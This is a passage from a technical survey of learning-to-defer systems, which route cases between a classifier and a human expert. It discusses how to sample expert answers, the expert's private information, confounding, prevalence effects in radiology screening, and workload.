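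If the team can choose which cases the expert answers, random selection wastes some of the expert's time on cases where the result is predictable. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, propose an algorithm called Disagreement on Disagreements. It begins with a large collection of candidate functions, each of which marks every input as "expert right" or "expert wrong", and then works as follows:

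1. Find inputs on which the remaining candidates disagree.
2. Obtain the expert's answers to some of those inputs.
3. Discard every candidate that any answer contradicts.
4. Repeat until the candidates nearly agree, then use one of them to mark a large set of unanswered cases and train the classifier and deferral rule on it.

They proved that the number of answers needed grows in proportion to $\log(1/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the error the team will tolerate. Their bound for randomly chosen answers grows roughly with $1/\epsilon^2$. Halving the tolerated error therefore roughly quadruples the bound for random answers but adds only a fixed number of answers to the first bound.

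The proof requires that some combination of classifier and deferral rule makes no errors, and that one of the candidates predicts the expert's errors perfectly. Human experts' errors are rarely that predictable. In the worked example, the chance that the expert gets ten unclear cases in a row right is $0.85^{10}$, or about 20%. So after ten answers, the algorithm will have discarded both the candidate that marks the expert as right on unclear cases and the one that marks the expert as wrong, with about 80% probability. Charusaie and colleagues tested the algorithm only on artificial data, with inputs between 0 and 1 and an expert who was always wrong above 0.3 and right below it. It needed fewer answers than random selection. They think the method can extend to experts with less predictable errors but leave that to later work.

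They also compared two ways to train when expert answers are scarce. Staged training fits the classifier first, using every case with a ground truth, and then fits the deferral rule. Joint training fits both at once, so it can use only the cases the expert answered. On CIFAR-10, staged training did better when most images had no expert answer, even if the joint model was pretrained on the unanswered images. Mozannar and Sontag's confidence method was also staged and came last, but they had 5,000 answers and imputed the rest, so their joint model could learn deferral from all 55,000 training images. With only a few hundred answers and no reliable way to impute the rest, staged training is the safer choice.

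Selecting which answers to collect also distorts simple averages. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by collecting answers at random with unequal but known probabilities. For each training case, the algorithm picks one expert at random, then sets the probability of consulting that expert according to how much the deferral rules it has not yet ruled out disagree about the case. Much as Gao and colleagues do with past rewards, it weights each answer by one over the probability of obtaining it, which makes the estimated loss correct on average.

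The same weighting can be done by hand. Suppose a team sends the expert one in five unclear cases and one in forty clear ones, which comes to 40 unclear and 20 clear cases a day. The expert gets about 34 of the unclear cases and 19 of the clear ones right, a raw accuracy of 88%. Weighting the unclear answers by 5 and the clear ones by 40 gives (34 × 5 + 19 × 40) / 1,000 = 93%, the expert's true accuracy over all 1,000 of the day's cases.

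On ten public datasets, DeSalvo and colleagues matched the accuracy of the standard method using less than 40% as many expert answers. Much of the reduction comes from consulting at most one expert per case, which alone halves the number of answers on the datasets with two experts. The experts were again programs, each always correct on one class and guessing on the others.

### Sending a random share of cases to the expert

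None of these methods fills the gap for an organisation with records only of routed cases, but it can still learn something about cases near the deferral threshold. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) uses a regression discontinuity design to compare cases just on either side of that threshold. Those cases are nearly identical, but the classifier answered some and the expert answered the others, so a jump in accuracy at the threshold measures the effect of deferring there. This local estimate could help a team decide whether to move the threshold a little, but it wouldn't reveal 100 unusual cases on which the classifier is confident.

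To learn how well the expert handles the kinds of cases the expert hasn't been answering, the team has to send the expert some of them. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for systems that learn while in use. Such a system sees whether an expert was right only after deferring to that expert, so its choices must be partly random.

The simplest version is to route a small random share of all cases, perhaps 5%, whatever the deferral rule recommends, and to record which cases they were. The number of answers needed to estimate an accuracy $p$ to within a margin $d$, with 95% confidence, is approximately

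$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}.$$

For the unclear cases, $p=0.85$ and $d=0.05$ give 3.84 × 0.1275 / 0.0025, or about 196 answers. A 5% share of the 1,000 daily cases contains ten unclear cases, so collecting these answers takes 20 days.

| Cases | Expert's accuracy | Margin | Answers needed | Days at a 5% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear | 85% | ±5 points | 196 | 20 |
| Unclear | 85% | ±2.5 points | 784 | 79 |
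| Clear | 95% | ±5 points | 73 | 2 |
| Clear | 95% | ±2 points | 457 | 12 |
| Clear | 95% | ±1 point | 1,825 | 46 |

A margin of five points is enough for the unclear cases. If the estimate is 85%, the true figure is probably between 80% and 90%, well above the classifier's 70% and above the 77% at which the system stops beating the expert alone. The same margin is too wide for the clear cases, where the classifier leads by only two points. With 12 answers, as in the X-ray experiment, the margin at 85% would be about 20 points. Hemmer and colleagues could use so few answers only because their image model had already learned which X-rays resemble each other.

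These figures are for one person and one kind of case. Estimating each of five team members separately on the unclear cases takes 980 answers, or 98 days at the same rate. This makes a shared model like Ramgolam and colleagues' attractive despite its assumptions.

Once the rule is running, the expert answers all 200 unclear cases a day, and a single day supplies enough answers if someone can establish the ground truth for them. The random share is then needed only for the 800 clear cases. Five percent of those is 40 extra cases a day, which raises the expert's workload by a fifth. The expert is two points less accurate than the classifier on clear cases, so the system loses about 0.8 correct answers a day if the expert's answers are final. The team can avoid that loss by keeping the classifier's answers and using the expert's only for measurement. The 100 unusual cases would supply about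 five answers a day, or 150 in a month. If the team examines those cases separately, this is plenty to show that the expert is right far more often than the 85% the team had assumed.

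## Allowing for information that only the expert has

A random share of cases shows how often the expert is right on each kind of case, where a case's kind depends only on the input $x$. But the expert can often tell apart cases that look identical to the system. For example, a doctor may have talked to the patient, or a fraud analyst may have phoned the customer. Information that the expert can use but the system's input lacks is the expert's private information.

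Madras and colleagues represent the information that only the expert has as auxiliary data $Z$, which the decision-maker sees as well as the model's input $X$. An organisation might keep $Z$ from the model for privacy reasons or because processing it takes too much computing power.

### Why the ideal rule still works

The ideal rule compares the classifier's best chance of being right with $P(m=y\mid x)$, the expert's chance. If the expert also sees private information $z$, that chance is an average over everything $z$ might be:

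$$P(m=y\mid x)=\sum_z P(z\mid x)\,P(m=y\mid x,z).$$

If the expert had the information when the team measured their accuracy, the measured accuracy is already this average, so nobody needs to know what $z$ was in any particular case.

In the worked example, suppose that 40 of the 200 unclear cases carry a note that only the expert sees.

| Unclear cases | Number | Classifier right | Expert right |
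|---|---|---|---|
| With a note | 40 | 20 (50%) | 40 (100%) |
| Without a note | 160 | 120 (75%) | 130 (81%) |
| All | 200 | 140 (70%) | 170 (85%) |

The deferral rule doesn't have access to the notes, so it compares the expert's 85% with the model's 70% and sends all 200 cases to the expert. The system gets 946 cases right, as before. Even a rule with access to the notes would send all 200, because the expert is better on both rows.

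### Where the average goes wrong

The 85% depends on the expert having the notes. Suppose the team instead collects the expert's answers on archived images without the notes, and the expert gets only 20 of those 40 cases right. The measured accuracy on unclear cases is then 150 out of 200, or 75%. The rule still defers, since 75% is higher than the classifier's 70%. But if the team requires an advantage of at least ten points to defer, the rule leaves all 200 cases with the classifier, and the system gets 916 right instead of 946.

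Radiology offers the best evidence on how much such context matters. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026, first circulated in 2023) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. For some readings, the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results). For others, they saw the predictions of an AI model trained only on images, or both, or neither. The history might help because, for example, a white area on an X-ray could be pus or blood. A persistent cough points to pneumonia, while the absence of one makes cancer more likely.

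The radiologists gave a probability for each condition, and the researchers measured its distance from the verdict of five specialists. The average distance was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Access to the patient's history reduced it by a modest 4.0%, or about 0.01, though the history may matter a great deal for a few patients, like the notes in the worked example. The five specialists had also seen the history, so part of the gain may be agreement among people who had read the same notes. But the results held when the researchers used other participants' readings as the standard.

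*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) uses these data to decide when to rely on the AI, a radiologist, or a radiologist with AI assistance. It keeps only the readings made without clinical history, 2,385 by radiologists alone and 2,385 with AI, so that it can compare the three options at a single cost of a radiologist's time. This is sensible for the comparison, but it means that the radiologists' accuracy is measured from the image alone. A hospital whose radiologists do read the history would probably underestimate their accuracy if it used those readings.

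The opposite error occurs when the team measures the expert's accuracy with the notes and the expert later loses access to them. This could happen if a hospital starts sending routed cases to a remote service that can't open patient records. In the worked example, the expert's accuracy on unclear cases falls from 85% to 75%, and the system gets 926 cases right instead of 946. If half of the notes are still available, it gets 936 right. Deferring is still the better choice here, and would become the worse one only if the expert got fewer than 10 of the 40 cases right without the notes.

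A team can guard against both errors by recording what the expert could see along with each answer. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) builds this into its method by treating the expert's answer as a function of the input and whichever extra source the system supplies. Its full form of training is demanding because it requires knowing how each expert performs on each case with each source.

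Even with correct averages, the rule can't identify the cases where the expert has extra information, which matters when the expert can't take every case. If the expert has time for only 40 unclear cases a day and the rule selects them without regard to notes, the expected gain over the classifier is 40 × 15% = 6 correct answers. If it selects 40 cases with notes, the expected gain is 20. To get those extra 14 answers, the model only needs a field in $x$ that records whether a note exists; it doesn't have to read the notes.

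### Testing whether the expert knows something extra

A team may not know whether its experts have any useful private information. Comparing accuracies won't settle the matter, because an expert can know something valuable and still make more mistakes than a model. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, proposed a test that avoids the comparison. Its starting hypothesis is that the expert adds nothing to $x$:

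$$y \perp m \mid x.$$

In words, among cases with the same $x$, the expert's answer is unrelated to the truth. The test looks for evidence against this by swapping answers:

1. Pair up cases whose inputs are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Count the expert's errors across all the pairs.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, exchange the expert's two answers. Then count the errors again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times, perhaps 1,000, and note how often the shuffled answers do at least as well as the real ones, with ties split at random.

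If the expert uses only $x$, luck determines which of two identical-looking cases gets which answer, so swapping the answers is as likely to remove errors as to add them. If swaps nearly always add errors, the expert must be telling the cases apart by something outside $x$.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. The physician had to admit or discharge each one. Hospitals already have a tool for this, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which rates a patient's risk from nine facts such as blood pressure, haemoglobin and liver disease. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted a discharge as correct if the patient neither died nor returned to hospital within 30 days.

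By this measure the physicians were right 55% of the time, and a rule that admitted only patients with a score above 7 was right 79% of the time. The swap test still showed that the physicians knew something the score didn't capture. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine facts, a swap would have added errors in 42 pairs, removed them in 2, and made no difference in the other 956. If the physicians had used only the nine facts, a split at least that lopsided would be as unlikely as getting 42 or more heads in 44 coin tosses, a chance of less than one in ten billion. With only 100 pairs the split was 5 to 1, which is weak evidence (a p-value of 0.061), so a small team may need to pool many records before the test can detect anything.

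The information is private only relative to those nine facts. Blood thinners, for example, make bleeding worse but aren't part of the score. A physician can ask about them, but they may also be in the patient's record, in which case the team could add them to $x$.

The result has a weakness in how it measures outcomes. An admitted patient counts as having needed admission if a specialist operates, but a discharged patient counts only after dying or coming back. Admission itself could therefore raise the chance of a recorded bad outcome, which would make the doctors' admission decisions look more skilled than they are. Alur and colleagues think the hospitals' staffing largely removes this problem, because a different doctor decides on the procedure. They also warn that the pairing doesn't scale to inputs with very many values, such as images.

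Passing the test doesn't mean that the system should defer. Suppose 100 patients have identical records and 40 of them will do badly. A physician admits 80 patients, including 39 of those 40, and is right about 58 of the 100. A classifier that discharges everybody is right about 60, so a loss that counts all errors equally keeps these patients with the classifier, which sends home all 40 who will do badly. If a missed patient instead counts as much as ten unnecessary admissions, the physician's errors add up to 41 + 10 = 51. The classifier's best option is then to admit everyone, for a total of 60, so the rule defers. The real physicians seem to have weighed errors in a similar way, since they admitted 99% of the patients who did badly. Whether the physician's private information changes the routing therefore depends on the penalties that the team puts in the loss.

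### Finding the kinds of case where the expert's view helps

The swap test gives a single result for all cases together, but a team routing cases wants to know where the expert's knowledge helps. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, tried to find out with 2,893 of the same patients. Grouping the patients by identical values on the nine facts produced 669 groups, most with only a handful of patients, far too few to judge the physicians group by group.

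They therefore used coarser groups. A group qualifies if no model from a chosen family can predict outcomes within it much better than a single constant guess. Formally, for every model $f$ in the family, the covariance between $f(x)$ and $y$ within the group is at most a small number $\alpha$. With simple decision trees as the family, more than 5,000 possible combinations of patient characteristics were reduced to seven groups. They can then check in each group whether the physician's decision still predicts the outcome, and consult the physician only where it does.

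They also proved that, within each group, a straight line fitted to predict the outcome from the expert's answer has a mean squared error at least $4\,\mathrm{Cov}(y,m)^2 - 2\alpha$ lower than that of any model in the family. For the 100 identical patients, the covariance is 0.39 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.07, so the line is guaranteed to lower the error by about 0.02 from the 0.24 of a constant guess.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, applied the method to diagnosing collapsed lungs from X-rays. Radiologists didn't beat the algorithms on average, but their judgement improved the predictions for nearly 30% of patients, and the method could identify those patients in advance. A hospital could send those patients to its radiologists and leave the rest to the model.

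Since the groups depend only on $x$, the method can find types of cases where notes are common, but not the individual cases that have them. If the 40 notes were spread evenly over the 200 unclear cases, the method would treat all 200 alike.

### When past decisions had unrecorded reasons

Private information also distorts what a system learns from records of past decisions. The reward-based method of Gao and colleagues reweights those records, assuming that no unrecorded fact influenced both the decision and its result. Such an influence, called confounding, can bias the estimates even when every outcome is recorded, unlike the selective labels problem, which arises because some outcomes are missing.

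Gao and Yin (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, give a small example, restated here with benefits instead of risks. All the patients look alike in the records, but half have a trait that only the doctor notices. Patients with the trait get 2 points of benefit if treated and 0 if not. The others get 0 if treated and 1 if not. The doctor treats 80% of the patients with the trait and 20% of the rest, for an average benefit of 1.2, compared with 1.0 if everybody were treated.

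The records suggest otherwise because four in five of the treated patients have the trait, which makes their average benefit 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. An algorithm that assumes this average applies to every patient concludes that treating everybody is better than leaving the decision to the doctor. It therefore defers no cases, and patients lose 0.2 points on average.

Gao and Yin correct for this with a limit, $\Gamma$, on how strongly unrecorded reasons may have affected the decisions. Let $\tilde\pi$ be the probability of the recorded decision given $x$, and $\pi$ its probability given the unrecorded reason as well. They assume

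$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\;\leq\;\frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\tilde\pi/(1-\tilde\pi)}\;\leq\;\Gamma.$$

At $\Gamma=1$ there are no hidden reasons. In the example, patients in the records are treated half the time, which is odds of 1. The doctor's true odds of treating patients with the trait are 0.8/0.2 = 4, so $\Gamma$ is 4. The method then scores the algorithm under the least favourable probabilities that the limit allows. With $\Gamma=4$, the estimate for treating everybody drops from 1.6 to 1.0, below the doctor's 1.2, and the cases go to the doctor. The doctor's figure needs no correction because the recorded outcomes came from the doctor's decisions.

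The result depends on the choice of $\Gamma$. When $\Gamma$ is 1.5, the cautious estimate in the example stays above 1.2 and the mistake remains. The true value generally can't be determined from the records alone, although Gao and Yin suggest using specialists' knowledge or estimating it from data. In their tests on lending and stroke treatment, the method did best when $\Gamma$ matched the real amount of confounding. Setting it too high reduced the gain, but the method still did better than a policy of never treating. Both tests used simulated decision-makers. A further test used five real annotators, but the researchers created the confounding by deleting selected records. The method has therefore not been tested on a real expert's unrecorded reasons.

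### Weighing private information against advice

In the basic form of learning to defer, the expert answers a routed case alone. If the expert also sees the classifier's answer, they have to judge how much more weight to give their own information. In the worked example, the expert should ignore the classifier on the 40 cases with notes and take it seriously on the other 160.

People tend not to adjust in this way. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* reports an online experiment in which participants forecast demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. They tended to average their own forecast with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they knew something useful, and this increased prediction error by 20% to 61%. Suppose the algorithm forecasts 100 sales and a participant who knows about a promotion correctly expects 160. Equal weights give 130,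 which wastes much of what the participant knows. On an ordinary day, when the algorithm's forecast of 100 is good, averaging it with a baseless hunch of 120 gives a worse forecast of 110. A routed expert who gives way to the classifier in a quarter of disagreements, regardless of the case, would lose 5 of the 40 answers that the notes make certain.

In a second experiment, telling participants which inputs the algorithm used reduced the error by 25%. In a third, steering them towards using only their private information to decide how far to deviate reduced it by 34%. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* instead asks the person how far the algorithm should move its forecast to account for what only they know, and proves in a simplified model that this gives more accurate predictions than asking for a full forecast. In the promotion example, the person would answer "up 60",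 and on an ordinary day "no change".

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. A radiologist who assumes independence can count one ambiguous shadow as two pieces of evidence. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) later attributed the underuse of AI predictions more to people's overconfidence in their own judgement than to distrust of the AI.

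Two theoretical papers examine when advice helps someone who has information of their own. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, emphasize how much the AI adds to what the person already knows. An accurate AI that repeats the expert's reading of the image adds little. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show that if the AI tends to be wrong where the person is right, and right where the person is wrong, the person can combine the two with a guaranteed improvement. Because of the notes, the expert is right on 20 cases that the classifier gets wrong, which is half of that pattern. Seeing the classifier's answer helps the expert only if the classifier is also right on cases that the expert would miss.

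## Measuring the expert on the cases that will be routed

In the worked example, a team that applies the expert's 93% average to the 200 unclear cases expects 186 correct answers from the expert and 776 + 186 = 962 from the system. The system actually gets 946. The team therefore expects the system to beat the expert working alone by 32 cases a day, twice the actual lead of 16.

Using the expert's average accuracy can also cause bad routing. Suppose the classifier were right on 88% of the unclear cases instead of 70%. The rule would compare 88% with the expert's 93% average and defer, although the expert is right on only 85% of these cases. The system would get six fewer cases right each day.

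The expert's average performance misleads for two reasons. Cases that are hard for a model are often hard for people too, so the deferral rule sends the expert harder cases than a random sample would contain. The expert may also judge the same case differently when the cases around it change. A team can check for the first problem by grouping the expert's existing answers by how hard the cases are for the model, but to check for the second it has to let the expert work through the mix of cases the rule will send.

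### When people and models find the same cases hard

In the worked example, the expert makes 70 errors a day, and 30 of them fall on the unclear cases, which make up a fifth of all cases. If the expert's errors were unrelated to difficulty, about 14 would fall on those cases.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found the same pattern at Google DeepMind. They asked people and an AI system to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models for factual errors. The AI rated each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of ratings that agreed with the most common one. It was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the people's majority vote on 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI's accuracy fell to 60.5% and the people's to 71.3%. Volunteers who labelled camera-trap photographs for Bondi and colleagues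 also did worse where the model was wrong.

Using the people's votes on those 280 sentences and the AI's ratings on the rest gave an accuracy of 89.3%, 1.6 points higher than the AI alone. Assuming that people would keep their 80.6% average on the low-confidence sentences would have led to a forecast of 90.6%, a gain of 2.9 points. The 89.3% is probably slightly too high, because Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 threshold from among those that scored best on the same sentences.

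Deferral can help when the model's and the expert's errors overlap only in part. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) measured this overlap image by image, using photographs of the back of the eye. The task was to decide whether a patient with diabetes had eye damage that needed a specialist. They used a verdict that several doctors had reached by discussion as the ground truth, and defined a doctor's chance of error on an image as the share of individual doctors whose grade disagreed with that verdict. The algorithm made fewer errors overall, about 4% against 5.5% for doctors, but doctors were less likely than the algorithm to err on about 5% of the images.

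Raghu and colleagues trained one small network to predict the algorithm's errors on each image and another to predict the doctors'. They ranked the images by the difference between the two predictions and gave the algorithm those where its advantage was largest. The network for doctors' errors learned from cases where doctors disagreed with each other, so it cannot recognise an image that all the doctors would misread in the same way.

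They then used the saved effort to collect more gradings of the remaining images. If a clinic can pay for one grading per image and the algorithm handles two thirds of the images, each remaining image can have three gradings and a majority vote. With the best split, the error rate fell to about 3.5%. Some of that gain comes from dividing the images well and some from collecting more opinions on the hard ones. Ranking the images by the true difference in error rates between the algorithm and the graders did much better than ranking them by the predicted difference, so predicting it more accurately would help a lot.

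The same approach would help in the worked example, but the gain depends on how often the experts make the same errors. If three colleagues, each 85% accurate, read all 200 unclear cases and err independently, their majority is right 93.9% of the time and the system gets 964 cases right. If they always give the same answer on half of the cases and err independently on the other half, the majority is right 89.5% of the time and the system gets 955 right. In both scenarios, the colleagues do 600 readings a day in total, fewer than the 1,000 needed for one expert to read every case.

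Even when the expert's and the model's errors only partly overlap, a routing rule may be unable to exploit the difference. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) covers 3,957 items from six areas related to safety. Committees of people were right where the AI was wrong on 12.7% of them, so a router that always picked whichever was right would score 78.0%, against 65.3% for the AI alone. The routing methods in the study did not consistently improve accuracy. The 200 unclear cases show a similar gap if the expert's and classifier's errors are independent. At least one of them is right on 191 cases, but even the ideal rule gets only 170 right, because $x$ doesn't show which of the two is right on a particular case.

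### When the mix of cases changes the expert

A deferral rule changes how often the expert sees each class, as well as how difficult the cases are. Pesenti and colleagues trained three deferral methods on chest X-rays, about 3% of which showed a collapsed lung. When the methods routed a tenth of the images, that tenth included between 38% and 48% of the collapsed lungs. At those rates, a radiologist who used to see about three collapsed lungs in every 100 images would see 12 to 16.

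Psychologists have studied the effect of such changes for two decades, mostly when targets become rarer. People tend to miss targets more often when they are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage-screening task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, bringing the share of images with cancer to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 images in one laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. False alarms rose from 20% to 27%, a difference that could be chance. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic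 were found by all six readers in the laboratory. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the settings differed in more than the share of cancers, since nobody's treatment depended on the laboratory readings.

The usual explanation is that people shift their decision threshold, the amount of evidence they want before reporting a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence, but their ability to tell targets from other things hardly changed. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true effect may be smaller than the published average.

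Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, offer a rival explanation for why people miss more targets when targets are rare. Sixty online participants searched for a letter T among Ls, and after a quarter of the searches they reported whether their minds had wandered. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses. Radiologists may be less prone to it than these volunteers, and nobody has settled how much each explanation contributes.

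Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, studied how radiologists read mammograms when cancers are common, as they become under a deferral rule. They took 758 mammograms from a Swedish hospital, half from women diagnosed with cancer within two years, according to a cancer registry, and half from women who stayed healthy. The hospital's radiologists had already judged these images during ordinary screening. Three study radiologists then read them without being told the proportion of cancers. Two readers judged each image, and if either flagged it, two of the radiologists discussed it and decided together. Six weeks later, the study radiologists repeated the readings with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas and gave each image a score.

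| | Cancers found (of 379) | Healthy women cleared (of 379) | Correct (of 758) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary screening | 232 (61%) | 373 (98%) | 605 (80%) |
| Half-cancer list, no AI | 307 (81%) | 255 (67%) | 562 (74%) |
| Half-cancer list, with AI | 284 (75%) | 326 (86%) | 610 (80%) |
| AI alone | 261 (69%) | 364 (96%) | 625 (82%) |

Without AI, the study radiologists found 75 more cancers than the original ones and raised 118 more false alarms. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and unconsciously lowered their thresholds. If a missed cancer counts as much as two false alarms, they did better than the original radiologists on this list, in which half the cases were cancers. If the two errors count equally, they did worse, with accuracy almost six points lower.

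The AI's threshold had been set to match an average radiologist in ordinary screening, so it moved the readers back towards how they read there. With its marks on the screen, the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had found before and caught 16 new ones. Radiologists in one reader position withdrew 21% of their earlier suspicions and those in the other withdrew 41%, and roughly a third of those withdrawals were mistakes.

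The mix of cases probably doesn't fully explain the result. The study radiologists were different people from the original ones. They also lacked earlier images and biopsy history, and their false alarms did not send any woman for more tests. The session with AI always came second, so practice may have helped. Half the cases in the study's list were cancers, a more extreme mix than most deferral rules would produce. Still, the direction of the effect agrees with Evans and colleagues, who found that radiologists report cancer more readily when the list contains more cancers.

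The galaxy experiment by Pesenti and colleagues points the other way. Participants sorted 150 images into smooth and non-smooth galaxies. They correctly classified 72% of the smooth ones when half of the images were smooth, 62% when nine in ten were, and 79% when one in ten was. Overall accuracy was 75% with the balanced mix and about 65% with either unbalanced mix. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that participants expected a more even split and began to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers.

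Feedback might explain part of the conflict. Caruso and colleagues found larger threshold shifts when people learned after each case whether they were right. They also discuss sorting tasks in which people who got no feedback broadened a category as its members became rarer. The galaxy participants got no feedback either, and broadening the rare category would produce their errors. But this is a guess, and a team that knows its new mix of cases still can't be sure which way its own expert will shift.

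### How far to trust a simulated team

Researchers compute most published figures for system accuracy from stored answers, taking the model's answer where the rule keeps the case and a person's recorded answer where it defers. Raghu and colleagues, for example, drew grades at random from those on file, and no doctor worked through the harder queue of deferred cases.

This procedure captures the overlap in difficulty, provided that the people answered the same cases the rule would route. It's also a reasonable way to compare two deferral rules on the same stored answers. It can't capture how the new queue affects the person. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues criticize studies that simulate AI triage with old screening decisions for this reason. On their own images, the old decisions would have predicted 605 correct readings, but radiologists reading the list in which half the cases were cancers, without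 AI, got 562 right.

A review of breast screening gives a rough idea of how simulations compare with practice. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, pooled five studies of AI triage and found that triage reduced recalls, in which a woman is called back for more tests, by 11%. Recalls fell by 8% to 22% in the four simulations but rose slightly in the only live trial, from 2.04% to 2.15% of women, which may be chance. The comparison is imperfect because the simulations dismissed low-risk images without a human reading and the trial didn't.

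Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, covered several uses of AI besides triage and excluded simulations that lacked a real reading comparison. Recalls fell by about a fifth in two of their six studies, rose by 13% in one and barely changed in the other three. They think the result depends on the triage threshold and on how the radiologists settle disagreements with the AI.

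Reweighting, which corrects for unevenly sampled expert answers, is also often used to correct a mismatched case mix by counting each cancer for less and each healthy case for more. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, reweighted results for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. At a realistic cancer rate of 0.6%, the estimated recall rate was 17% when a radiologist read first and 21% when the AI did, many times the 2% in the live trial. The calculation corrects the proportions but assumes that readers raise false alarms at the same rate whatever the mix. Applied to the half-cancer list of Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, it gives a recall rate of 33%, while the original radiologists' decisions on the same images give 1.9%.

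Small errors in a simulation matter because the gains from deferral are often small. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) predicts team accuracy from a theory of human and machine errors, and on two image collections its predictions were off by an average of 2.1 and 2.6 points. The system in the worked example is only 1.6 points more accurate than the expert alone, and an eight-point drop in the expert's accuracy on the routed cases erases that lead. The drop was six points in the mammogram study and ten points on the galaxies. Neither figure transfers directly to another task, but a simulated lead of one or two points is too small to justify deployment without a live test.

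### Testing the expert on the new queue

A team can check its forecast before the rule goes live:

1. Sort recent cases with known answers into bands by the classifier's confidence, and work out the classifier's and the expert's accuracy in each band.
2. Run the deferral rule on a further set of cases without acting on it, and collect the ones it would route, in the proportions in which they occur.
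3. Give the expert this batch as a block, with the information, time limits and feedback that they will have in real use.
4. Compare the result with the break-even points, which are 77% for beating the expert alone and 70% for beating the classifier.

The bands sometimes show that part of the queue shouldn't go to the expert. Suppose 50 of the 200 unclear cases are so poor that the classifier gets 30 right and the expert 28. The expert then gets 142 of the other 150 right. Leaving the 50 with the classifier raises the system's total from 946 to 948 and cuts the expert's workload by a quarter. It also changes the mix of cases the expert sees, so the team should test the new queue too.

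As with the random share, about 200 cases are enough if the expert scores 85%. If the expert scores 80% on 200 cases, the plausible range is about 74% to 86%, and the team needs nearly 1,000 cases, or five days of routed work, to be reasonably sure that the system beats the expert alone. Spreading the batch over several days keeps fatigue from distorting the result. The team should count misses and false alarms separately, because a threshold shift can raise one and lower the other without changing accuracy.

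The two measurements have to use the same scoring. In a later round, Jain and colleagues gave raters only the 611 sentences with the lowest AI confidence, and the raters got 69.3% of the original 280 right. That figure averages individual ratings, while the earlier 71.3% was a majority vote, so comparing them doesn't show whether the new queue changed the raters' judgement.

After launch, the team can slip cases with known answers into the routed queue, using the method of Evans and colleagues. In their study, radiologists learned that a case was a test only when they tried to file an abnormal report, and none reported spotting one earlier. The inserted cases should have the same class mix as the queue, or the test will shift the expert's threshold.

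## Setting the workload of an expert who tires

A test batch gives one accuracy figure for the whole routed queue, which can hide a decline in the expert's accuracy between the first case of the day and the last. In the worked example, the expert answers 200 unclear cases a day. If the expert is much less accurate on the last 50 than on the first 50, the classifier should perhaps decide those last cases itself. That depends on how much real experts' accuracy declines, and the evidence is less uniform than papers on learning to defer tend to suggest.

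### How much experts decline over a day

Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists read test sets of mammograms at workshops. Specificity, the share of healthy cases that a reader correctly clears, fell from 82.74% between eight and ten in the morning to 71.70% between ten and noon. It rose to 81.39% in mid-afternoon and fell to 73.95% after four o'clock. The readers' success at finding cancers didn't change significantly at any point. Fatigue that only builds up wouldn't produce these swings in specificity, though a lunch break might account for them. A third of the test cases were malignant, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

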